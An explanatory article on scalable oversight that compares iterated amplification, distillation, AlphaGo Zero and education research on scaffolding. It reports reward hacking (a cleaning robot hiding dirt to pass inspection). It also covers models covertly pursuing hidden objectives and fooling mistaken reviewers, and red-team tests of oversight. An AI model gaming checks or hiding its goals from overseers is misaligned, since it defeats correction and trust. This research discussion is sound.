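# How far ahead of a learner its supervision should be

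## What does it mean for supervision to be just beyond the learner?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Many of its methods are meant to improve the training signal, which is the labels, scores or criticism a model learns from. A familiar idea from teaching is that a lesson should be slightly beyond what the pupil can already do, because a pupil gains little from material they have mastered and cannot follow a lesson that assumes too much. Researchers have applied versions of this idea to AI models, sometimes to explain how models learn fastest and sometimes to argue that people can keep control of models as they grow more capable.

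### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that the model's outputs move toward some standard. The supervisor supplies that standard, and may be a person, a program, another model, or people and models together. The learner is the model or person in training.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the training signal can come from. For some tasks, such as playing Go, a program can provide the signal by applying the rules to determine who won. For others, a person can provide it by labelling an image, steering a robot by remote control, or judging how well the robot did on its own. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.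 No single person can perform these tasks, or take in enough of what an agent observed to judge what it did. An agent could in principle learn from the outcomes, such as several years of growth figures following an economic policy, but this would be very slow.

The signal comes in several forms. A demonstration shows the learner a whole performance to copy. A label gives the right answer to one question, and a reward is a number that scores something the learner did. In a comparison, the supervisor picks the better of two outputs without having to say how good either is. A critique describes in words what is wrong with an output, and it can go to the learner or to a person who then scores the output. These forms require different abilities from the supervisor. Giving a demonstration requires being able to do the task, while comparing two attempts only requires recognising the better one.

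### When people cannot judge the work

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which introduced the term "scalable oversight", treated the problem as a shortage of time for evaluation. The ideal standard for an office-cleaning robot is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which a robot can pass by hiding the dirt. The paper suggested combining a few thorough inspections with many quick ones.

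*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus from cost to ability. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, with labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable after models reach human level. Its example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on outdated studies, debunked ones and a good deal of social media. A person without medical training can't easily tell which of these its answer draws on.

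A supervisor can still be weaker than the learner because of cost, even when stronger supervisors are available. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that even if people could judge whether any given action of a very powerful model was acceptable, judging every action would cost too much. Developers therefore delegate to cheaper AI judges, which are typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

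Weak judgement does more damage than slow judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that merely lack clear criteria from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few could write down the rule. But they can be systematically wrong about what a body of research implies. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without supporting evidence. On tasks like that, a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct, and training on approval makes things worse because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

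Mathematics is a milder case because a patient expert can find out whether a proof is right, while there is no such assurance for a safety assessment or an economic plan. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians pose research problems to AI models and check the answers. After the first round in 2026, team member Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that checking was surprisingly hard. Some errors were ones no human who understood the terms would make, so an expert's sense of where proofs usually go wrong was less helpful. The team planned to pay anonymous reviewers for the second round.

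*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses how to give accurate training supervision when tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Most answers are proposals and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a supervision protocol in production.

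### Reinforcement learning, distillation and on-policy training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This feedback contains little detail. If the model writes a page of working and ends with the wrong number, the score indicates that the attempt failed but not which line was wrong.

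Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher model. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. The student can copy the teacher's finished answers or match the teacher's probabilities, which provide more information. Either way, it receives guidance at every token.

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its way of choosing what to do next. Training is on-policy when the learner trains on outputs it generated itself, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. The difference matters because each token depends on the ones before it. A student trained only on a teacher's flawless solutions has never seen what to do after a mistake, so once it makes one, it has to continue from text unlike its training data. On-policy distillation addresses this by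 having the student write the answer while the teacher grades each token.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays superb moves, but in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of your own moves, from blunder to brilliant.

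A strong teacher can still guide a particular student poorly. Song and Zheng (2026) stress in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that useful supervision depends on what the teacher knows at the student's current state, meaning the question plus everything the student has written so far. A teacher that would never have made the student's mistake may give misleading advice about how to continue from it.

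### Signal gap and ability gap

"Just beyond the learner" can describe two distances. The signal gap is how far the signal's target lies beyond what the learner now produces. The ability gap is how much more capable the supervisor is than the learner, and it is negative when the supervisor is weaker.

Suppose a grandmaster teaches a beginner who knows how the pieces move but keeps leaving them undefended. She would win every game between them, so the ability gap is very large. She sets up a position with one unprotected black knight and asks whether White can take it for free. The beginner gets such puzzles right about half the time, so the signal gap is small. On another day, she hands over the record of a world championship game and says "play like this". The signal gap is now enormous because it depends on the lesson, even though the ability gap between the two players hasn't changed.

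The two gaps come apart in the other direction as well. Song and Zheng describe on-policy self-distillation, in which teacher and student are versions of the same model and the teacher also sees something extra, such as a worked solution. There need be no ability gap at all, yet the teacher's predictions can be better than the student's because of what it has been shown. Comparisons are another case. If a rater picks the better of two answers that the learner wrote, the target is something the learner has already produced once, so the signal gap is small whether the rater is a professor or a first-year student. (The professor will pick the right one more often.)

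Researchers can put rough numbers on the signal gap. Where an attempt either succeeds or fails, the natural measure is the pass rate p, the share of the learner's attempts that succeed: a task with p = 0.9 asks for little that is new, and a task with p = 0.01 asks for a lot. In distillation the measure is disagreement between two sets of probabilities. Thinking Machines used a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the tokens x that the student writes, of

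$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),$$

where π stands for the probability each model gives to that token after the same preceding text. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the difference is about 0.2. If the teacher would have given it 0.005, the difference is about 4.6. When the two models behave identically the average is zero.

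In one of the company's examples, the ability gap was wide but the signal gap was mostly narrow. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher, with 235 billion parameters, solved the problem correctly. It penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written.

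Both measures are imperfect. Divergence counts every difference, including style, so two equally able models that phrase things differently would still show a gap. A pass rate measures how hard a whole task is for one learner, but not which step is hard.

### Three claims about a small lead

People who recommend supervision slightly ahead of the learner may mean that a small lead is enough to keep the learner improving, that a small lead is better than a large one, or that small steps keep a system safe. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

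To say that a small lead is enough is to claim that a learner can keep improving under a supervisor only slightly ahead of it. Iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, relies on this claim. Its supervisor is a person working with several copies of the current model, and together they are only "modestly smarter" than the model alone. Running the loop for many rounds and seeing whether the learner keeps improving or stalls would test the claim, with no need for a comparison with a stronger supervisor. Sustained improvement would support it even if a stronger supervisor could have brought the learner to the same level in a tenth of the time. A stall is harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have lost its lead along the way, in which case the experiment is no longer testing the claim.

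To show that a small lead is better, an experimenter has to vary the lead while holding the learner, the tasks and the training budget fixed, and then find that results peak at a small lead and decline beyond it. Educational psychologists make a similar claim about the zone of proximal development, the range of things a pupil can do with help but not yet alone. For models, Song and Zheng describe studies that predict a student's final error from the student's size, the amount of training text and the quality of the teacher. These studies vary the teacher's strength, but a stronger teacher usually also produces text further from what the student would write, so a bad result could come from either gap. A cleaner experiment would change the exercises while keeping the same teacher, or change the teacher while keeping the same exercises. A larger teacher also takes more computing power to run,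 so under a fixed budget the student gets less training, and the stronger teacher may produce worse results for that reason alone.

The safety claim is instead about whether the learner behaves as its overseer intends. An overseer is a supervisor who is also responsible for ensuring this. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a plan that relies on the safety claim. One generation of AI agents works with human researchers to gather evidence on whether the next generation is covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess its own successor. The hope is that as long as the capability gap stays small at each stage, the current model can do the research needed to align the next one. In this plan, a small gap means that each agent is slightly weaker than the one it helps to assess, whereas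 in amplification the supervisor is slightly stronger than the learner.

A rising learning curve cannot support the safety claim, because a learner that is getting better at the task can produce the same curve as one that is getting better at satisfying a mistaken reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment at any stage could look compelling and still contain errors that nobody catches, even if no agent is attempting sabotage. Evidence has to come from tests in which someone knows the truth and the overseer does not. Bowman and colleagues develop one such test, called sandwiching: non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts who took no part until then judge how well they succeeded. Ansh, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recommends a harsher test for models that may be working against their overseers, in which an opposing team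 builds copies of the model that try to undermine the oversight method. An overseer that passes either test at one step would still have to pass at later steps, with more capable models.

The last two claims can support opposite choices. If students learn less from teachers far above them, that is a reason to choose a teacher only modestly more capable than the student. But a far more capable overseer should, other things equal, catch more of what goes wrong. For example, the grandmaster should be better at detecting cheating in the beginner's games than a slightly stronger beginner would be.

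When a model outperforms every available supervisor, no one is skilled enough to act as the grandmaster, seeing what the model is about to learn and choosing the next exercise accordingly. Ansh notes that ordinary machine learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model. When they are not, he sees two responses: strengthen the overseer until it is ahead again, or get the model to generalise well from imperfect labels. How promising each looks depends on which gap matters. If a learner mainly needs a small signal gap, a supervisor may not need to be more capable overall, provided it can find or assemble outputs slightly better than the model's usual ones, for instance by comparing several attempts or using information the model lacks. But the grandmaster's easy puzzles may have worked only because a grandmaster chose them. A weaker player might have set puzzles just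 as close to the beginner's level that taught a bad habit without either of them noticing.

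## Why did iterated amplification rely on an overseer only modestly ahead?

Iterated amplification is a way to supervise a learner when no much stronger overseer is available. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out an early version in 2016 under the name ALBA. He assumed that an overseer can safely train an AI system through feedback as long as the overseer is smarter, and he designed ALBA to keep the overseer smarter as the system improved. The designer caps the learner's capacity so that it stays weaker than the person training it. A "bootstrapping" protocol then has many copies of the trained learner work together to oversee the next learner, whose cap is slightly higher.

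In this design the overseer has to be ahead, but nothing requires the lead to be small. It is small because a group of copies is usually only somewhat better than one copy, and no better overseer is on hand. (Even a smarter overseer may not know enough about how the learner produced its work to judge it, a difficulty that researchers call the informed oversight problem.)

Christiano later renamed the bootstrapping step and explained it in *Capability amplification* (2019), a LessWrong essay. Suppose a question-answering system has no answer when asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds can still use it to find the answer. They ask how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. The system could already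 supply both figures, and the person contributed the idea of comparing them.

The essay argues that improving a system in this way should be easier than building a good one from scratch. The designer starts from a system only slightly weaker than the goal, and the amplified system can take up to a day over work that the original does in one second. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment that the starting point helps. He pointed out that if people could efficiently amplify any weak system, they could start with a randomly initialised network and repeat the step until the problem was solved. He found the extra time and computing power more promising. A day is 86,400 seconds, so the amplified system may take tens of thousands of times as long as the original for what could be a slight improvement.

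Christiano also formalized the idea as reachability. One system is reachable from another if a chain of systems connects them and each system in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before. The size of the steps does not matter, so a thousand tiny improvements count as much as three big ones. The chain breaks only at a level that amplification cannot get past. As an example of where it might break, Christiano describes a team trying to write a textbook on general relativity when its members have never learned calculus and each work for only one day.

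### How the overseer and the learner improve together

Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training procedure in 2018. H is the person, X is the learner, and Amplify(X) is the composite of H and several copies of X. To answer a question, H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes a final answer. X then learns to produce that final answer without H or the subquestions.

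X needs far more practice than a person has time to supervise, so the procedure includes another model, H′, which learns to imitate H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, while the program records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would ask next and what H would conclude.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers further questions with X's help.
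4. X trains on the questions and answers that H′ and X have produced together.

H′ can learn from much less data than X because it only has to split questions and combine answers. But it has to train throughout, because X's subanswers change as X improves and H may respond differently to the new ones. The copies of X inside the composite are slightly out of date because they are a running average of X over 1,000 batches of training data. The researchers used this average because early experiments suggested that it made training more stable.

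At first the learner, X, answers at random and is no help to the human overseer, H, so X can only learn the answers that H works out alone. Once X gives those answers reliably, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. Christiano and colleagues write that the composite of H and X is at each point "modestly smarter than X working on its own", and that X "chases this moving target".

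One of their test problems, permutation powering, shows how far ahead the composite is. A permutation is a rule for rearranging things, such as a shuffle that always moves the cards in a deck in the same way. Write σᵏ(x) for the position, after k shuffles, of the card that started at position x. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle and splits every longer question in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))).$$

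Suppose one shuffle moves the card at position 1 to position 3, the card at 3 to 7, the card at 7 to 2, and the card at 2 to 5. To find σ⁴(1), H asks X where a card at position 1 will be after two shuffles, and X answers 7. H then asks the same question about position 7, and X answers 5, which is σ⁴(1). To find σ⁵(1), H would also look up where a single shuffle sends the card at position 5.

H can work out two or three shuffles without X, using look-ups alone. After X has learned those, the composite can do four to seven. After X has learned four to seven, the composite can do eight to fifteen, and two more rounds take it to 63, the largest number in the test.

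H could also skip the training and keep splitting each question until only single shuffles were left. That overseer would be far ahead of X from the start, but the number of look-ups doubles with each level of splitting. A problem with 32 shuffles needs only 32 look-ups, but one that had to be halved thirty times would need about a billion. Christiano and colleagues note that working through the full decomposition was inefficient on every task they tried. The composite therefore looks only one step ahead, and training X after each step keeps the work needed for the next step manageable.

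"Modestly smarter" describes the average lead over many questions, and on any single question the lead may be zero or very large. When X has just mastered three shuffles, it does as well on them as the composite and has nothing left to learn from it there. On six shuffles, X may be close to guessing while the composite is mostly right, so the signal gap is about as wide as it can be.

The composite is also a little less reliable on hard questions than X is on the easier ones, because several of X's answers all have to be right. If X answers questions about three shuffles correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the composite will answer questions about six shuffles correctly about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern during training. X, which was imitating the composite, was always less accurate than the composite on questions of the same difficulty.

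### The five tasks

The researchers tested the method on five puzzles of this kind, in which the problems grew to a size of 64.

| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many shuffles | Two runs of half as many shuffles | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
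| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a connected group of points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

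The baseline was ordinary supervised learning, trained on the true answers. Amplification also solved the tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown" and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning took tens of millions of true answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Those totals count different things. X still practised on a huge number of questions, but H′ and copies of X supplied the answers, which reduces the work an expert would have to do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account for general readers, describes the goal as matching supervised learning with less information rather than surpassing it.

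The same comparison offers some evidence that a small lead is no better than a large one. The baseline learned from true answers, which are what a supervisor who never made mistakes would provide, so its ability gap was much larger than that of Amplify(X). If learners did better with a supervisor just ahead of them, amplification should have needed fewer training steps than the baseline, but it needed modestly more.

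In both conditions, however, a curriculum kept the problems near X's level. Training began with problems of size 8, and the program raised the maximum size whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. About half the problems were at the current maximum, and the program drew the rest from the whole range up to it. Christiano and colleagues describe this curriculum as unrelated to amplification, because supervised learning also needed one to master the tasks in a reasonable time. That would fit a learner that benefits from a small signal gap even when its supervisor has all the answers. But they mention the need for a curriculum only in passing and did not set out to test it.

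In these experiments, H was a program the researchers wrote to split every problem correctly, so the results don't indicate whether people can split up problems that matter to them. The program also received a true answer whenever it asked the most basic kind of question, such as what a single shuffle does. The researchers chose the practice questions so that X would practice every subquestion H might ask, whereas on a real problem a designer would have to work out what those subquestions were.

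The iterated amplification paper gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask copies of X to estimate construction costs, forecast ridership, and look for groups that each design would serve badly. H would then have to weigh cheaper construction against a longer walk to the station for some residents, and no look-up table contains the right answer. X is supposed to learn such value judgements from how H combines the subanswers.

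### Is a 10% advantage enough?

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification could work on problems like this because even a small advantage over a single agent is enough. In response to the worry that teamwork is often inefficient, they write that ten agents working together still provide a useful training signal if they perform "10% better" than one. This argument gives no reason to think that ten agents who did 50% better would make a worse supervisor, and if anything it suggests that they would make a better one.

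Whether 10% is enough depends on how well X copies the composite. Suppose that a single number could measure ability, that each round of amplification multiplies it by 1.1, and that X retains a fraction r of the composite's ability after training. Each round then multiplies X's ability by 1.1r. If r is 0.98, X doubles its ability in nine or ten rounds. If r is 0.95, doubling takes about sixteen rounds, and if r is 0.90, X gets slightly worse each round. If the composite were instead twice as able as X, an r of 0.90 would still make X 1.8 times as able after one round. Real ability is not a single number, but this calculation shows why a designer might want a larger lead if it were practical to get one.

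### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

In board games, supervision can be further ahead of the learner. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The learner, or apprentice, is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations from the current position before choosing a move. The network plays against itself, the search finds better moves for positions from those games, and the network trains to predict the search's choices. The improved network then guides the search toward promising moves, which makes the search stronger for the next round.

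According to Anthony and colleagues, two factors control how fast this loop learns. The performance gap between the apprentice and the expert sets an upper bound on how good the next apprentice can be, and the quality of the copying determines how close it gets to that bound. On this account, a wider gap helps, provided the network can still copy the expert well.

Their expert did have a wide lead. They first trained a network on the moves of an ordinary search until it played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. They then used the network to guide the search, and the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. (Giving the original search twice as many simulations produced a win rate of only 56%.) On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use for ratings, a player who is D points ahead has an expected score of

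$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. The network and the original search were about equal, so the new expert had roughly that lead over the network it would train. Later apprentices comfortably outplayed the experts from earlier rounds. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier tournament champion, with both running 10,000 iterations per move.

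DeepMind independently developed a version of the same method for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that "becomes its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017). The program began with random play and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and in its longest run it played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rates the finished program's network at 3,055 Elo points alone and 5,185 with search. With a deficit of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

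Those ratings come from a tournament in which the program had five seconds per move. A search during training took about 0.4 seconds, so the lead was probably smaller while the network was learning, but it is unlikely to have been small. Five seconds is between three and four doublings of 0.4, so even at a generous 200 points per doubling, the extra time would account for about 730 points and leave a lead of 1,400. The ratings also describe the end of training, and the lead may have been different earlier. Still, the learner improved from random play to superhuman strength under a supervisor this far ahead, which is good evidence that self-improvement doesn't need a small ability gap.

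The signal gap is harder to read from these figures, because Elo measures whole games and the network learned from individual moves. A game of Go can last a couple of hundred moves, so a player who chooses slightly better each time will almost always win. The search also starts from the network's suggestions, so its choice may often be close to what the network would have played. But Silver and colleagues report that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the network. In Hex, a network trained on 100,000 of the search's moves still failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, though some of the moves the network preferred may have been just as good.

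Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught program at first, as one might expect when the supervisors are so far ahead of a beginner, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The human games were fixed, so the network had less to learn from them as it improved, while the search became stronger whenever the self-taught network did.

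*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post by Christiano, presented AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for his own approach, with the program's search in the role of amplification. He did not want to use the search outside games, because a system that searched for the best way to reach a simple goal in the real world would not stay faithful to what people want. Replacing the search with a person who splits up questions removes that danger, but it also removes the rules of Go, which determine who has won even when both players are bad. According to OpenAI, AlphaGo Zero reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. When a reader raised a similar point under the post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

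The rules also let DeepMind check that its supervisor was improving. Anthony and colleagues, comparing the two programs, note that AlphaGo Zero switched to a new expert only after it had beaten the current one. People who amplify an overseer for transit planning can't test a new overseer by playing it against the current one. If the composite stopped being better than X, or began to make mistakes that H did not notice, X could keep imitating it just as accurately.

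## What does education research show about help pitched just beyond a pupil?

Iterated amplification relies on a supervisor only modestly ahead of the learner because no better one is available. Schools rarely have that problem. An adult who teaches six-year-olds to count is far more capable than any of them, but she can choose how hard a task to set and how much help to give. Educational psychologists have run experiments on these choices since the 1970s. Many of these experiments draw on the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934.

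### The zone of proximal development

Vygotsky distinguished a child's actual developmental level, which is what the child can do alone, from the level of potential development, which is what the child can do "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". He called the distance between the two the zone of proximal development.

Vygotsky used this idea to challenge two assumptions of his time. The first was that testing what children can do alone is enough to measure their development. Suppose two girls each solve ten problems out of twenty alone, but with a teacher's hints one solves eighteen and the other eleven. As *Negative Feedback as Regulation and Second Language Learning* (Aljaafreh and Lantolf, 1994) explains Vygotsky's view, the first girl is more advanced and will probably progress faster. The second assumption was that teaching has to wait until a child is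 ready. According to Simply Psychology's *Zone of Proximal Development*, Vygotsky believed that good teaching aims one step ahead of what a child can already do and so drives development forward.

Vygotsky's definition of the zone excludes tasks that a child can already do alone and tasks that remain impossible with help, but it does not identify a best point between them. It also places almost no condition on the helper, who may be an adult or a slightly older child. A better helper might widen the zone by explaining a problem that a weaker helper could not. Vygotsky's idea therefore limits the signal gap but requires only that the ability gap be positive.

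### Scaffolding and contingent help

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the term "scaffolding" for help that lets a child complete a task too hard to do alone. Vygotsky never used the word; later researchers connected it with his zone of proximal development. According to Simply Psychology, one adult in the study tutored thirty children aged three, four and five as each built a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks.

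The tutor had six functions. She got the child interested, simplified the task to what the child could manage, and kept the child working toward the goal. She also pointed out important features and mistakes, kept frustration down, and demonstrated solutions for the child to imitate. Simplifying the task narrows the signal gap without changing the final goal, because the tutor takes over the parts the child can't yet do.

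She also gave more direct help after a failure and less direct help after a success, which researchers call contingent help. Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, the text of a talk he gave in 2002, distinguishes five levels of help:

1. General encouragement or a warning, such as "You have a go".
2. A specific suggestion in words, such as looking for the next biggest blocks.
3. A specific suggestion with a gesture, such as pointing at the blocks.
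4. A choice between two options.
5. A demonstration of the next step.

If a child can't act on a level 2 suggestion, the tutor immediately offers more help. If the child succeeds at level 3, the tutor drops back to level 1 or 2 when a similar step comes up. Wood treats each move as a hypothesis about how much help the child needs. Aljaafreh and Lantolf used a similar method with adults learning English. The tutor began with a vague hint about an error and became more specific until the learner could respond, so the amount of help required was a measure of progress.

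Wood suspects that tutoring works best when children are starting to recognise a correct step but can't yet produce it, because they can then judge their own attempts.

### Does contingent help work?

The earliest evidence came from a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton observed mothers helping their four-year-olds with a construction task. According to Simply Psychology, the most effective mothers gave more specific help when the child struggled and less specific help when the child did well. Those mothers may have differed from the others in other ways, so an experiment was the natural next step.

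*An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) compared four ways of teaching the block task to 32 children, in groups of eight. One group received contingent help. The other three received demonstrations, spoken instructions, or a "swing" between the two. Children in the contingent group did much better when they later tried the task alone.

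Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives the effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69. These are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 3.25 means the average child in the contingent group would outscore more than 99.9% of the comparison group. Hendrick considers effects this large implausible. With only eight children per group, a few unusually keen ones could distort the result.

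In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigned to the same four kinds of teaching. Children given contingent help did no better than the others when they worked alone. Tutors followed the protocol about as closely as in 1978 (68.9% of the time, against 70%), so less accurate tutoring is unlikely to explain the difference. According to Hendrick, the other three groups performed much like their counterparts in the original study. The 1978 contingent group was the exception, and its eight children had attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication.

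On this task, adjusting the help to each success or failure worked no better than simply demonstrating. Nienke Smit, who led the replication, does not conclude that scaffolding never works. She suggested to Hendrick that three-year-olds may have trouble staying focused on a task they share with an adult. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she argues that good help depends on timing and fine-tuning, which a simple rule leaves out. Wood had reached a similar view by 2002. He had once thought it fairly easy to decide when to intervene, but no longer believed anyone could say in advance how long to let a particular pupil struggle.

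*Teacher Scaffolding in Small-Group Work*, by van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, reports that contingent help is also rare in ordinary classrooms. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, by van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015), tested such help with 30 Dutch teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 during a classroom project on the European Union. Seventeen of the teachers took part in a training programme. In one exchange, a teacher asks what "internal market" means, and a pupil replies that it has to do with the market on Sunday. It would be contingent to offer a stronger hint by asking how the term relates to the European Union and trade, but not to tell the pupil to carry on working.

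Training raised the share of contingent exchanges from 43% to 87%, while among untrained teachers it rose from 42% to 45%. But pupils who received more contingent help did not gain more on either of two tests. Contingent help was linked to gains only on the multiple-choice test, and only after the researchers adjusted for how hard pupils said they had worked. More contingent help then went with larger gains when groups spent long periods working alone, but with smaller gains when the teacher came by often. Perhaps a group that sees its teacher every few minutes can recover from a badly pitched hint, but that would explain equal results, not better ones.

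The training also increased the time groups worked alone from about five minutes at a stretch to more than nine, presumably because diagnosing a group's problem takes a while. Because both contingency and time alone had changed, van de Pol and colleagues could not attribute differences between trained and untrained teachers to contingency. They instead related pupils' results to how contingent the help was and how long groups worked alone, which is weaker evidence about causes. They note that earlier one-to-one tutoring experiments, on structured or hands-on tasks, generally favoured contingent help. Hendrick adds that the two experiments closest to the 1978 design also had small samples.

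### How hard should the task be?

A teacher who gives contingent help usually keeps the task fixed and varies how much of it the pupil does alone. Another way to change the signal gap is to set a different task. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, designed a way for tutoring software to choose the hardest exercise that a pupil can still solve. Let x be the pupil's ability, a the difficulty of an exercise, and a_min the difficulty of the easiest exercise available. The expected reward for setting the exercise is

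$$(a-a_{\min})\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)}}.$$

The fraction is the pupil's chance of success, which is 50% when difficulty equals ability. Harder exercises earn a larger reward but pupils solve them less often, so the expected reward peaks at an intermediate difficulty. The peak comes at a success rate of 50% for a pupil whose ability is 2 units above the easiest exercise, and at about 79% for a pupil 6 units above it. The 85% rule, which comes from research on learning algorithms, would instead set the same target for both pupils. Adding one very easy exercise lowers a_min, which lowers the recommended difficulty for every pupil.

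Using past records from tutoring systems, Girard and colleagues estimated that their new rules for choosing exercises would yield higher rewards than the recorded choices. They acknowledge that the reward does not directly measure learning, so their result does not show that pupils learn most from exercises of the recommended difficulty.

There is better evidence that the right amount of help depends on what a pupil already knows. Help that benefits beginners gets in the way of more knowledgeable pupils, which is called the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) traces this research to the mid-1990s. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that beginners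 learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while knowledgeable pupils learned more with low support (d = 0.428 in the opposite direction). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support would outscore about 69% of beginners with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education, and few of the studies involved primary schools.

These results fit a preference for a moderate signal gap. Support shrinks a step that is too large for a beginner but already small for an advanced pupil. The results don't show what size of step is best, because they compare only high and low support, with nothing in between. Still, there is stronger evidence for choosing support based on what pupils know at the start than for adjusting it after every success and failure.

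Productive failure is harder to reconcile with a preference for small steps. In this method, pupils first attempt a problem they don't yet have the tools to solve, and the teacher explains the solution afterwards. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment in which 133 pupils in Singapore, aged 14 and 15, learned about standard deviation. Some spent forty minutes in groups trying to devise a formula to show which of three footballers had scored most consistently over twenty years. Each group produced about six solutions, but none found the standard formula or another that worked reliably. The teacher then compared their solutions and taught the standard one. The other pupils had the same teacher but learned the formula before attempting the football problem.

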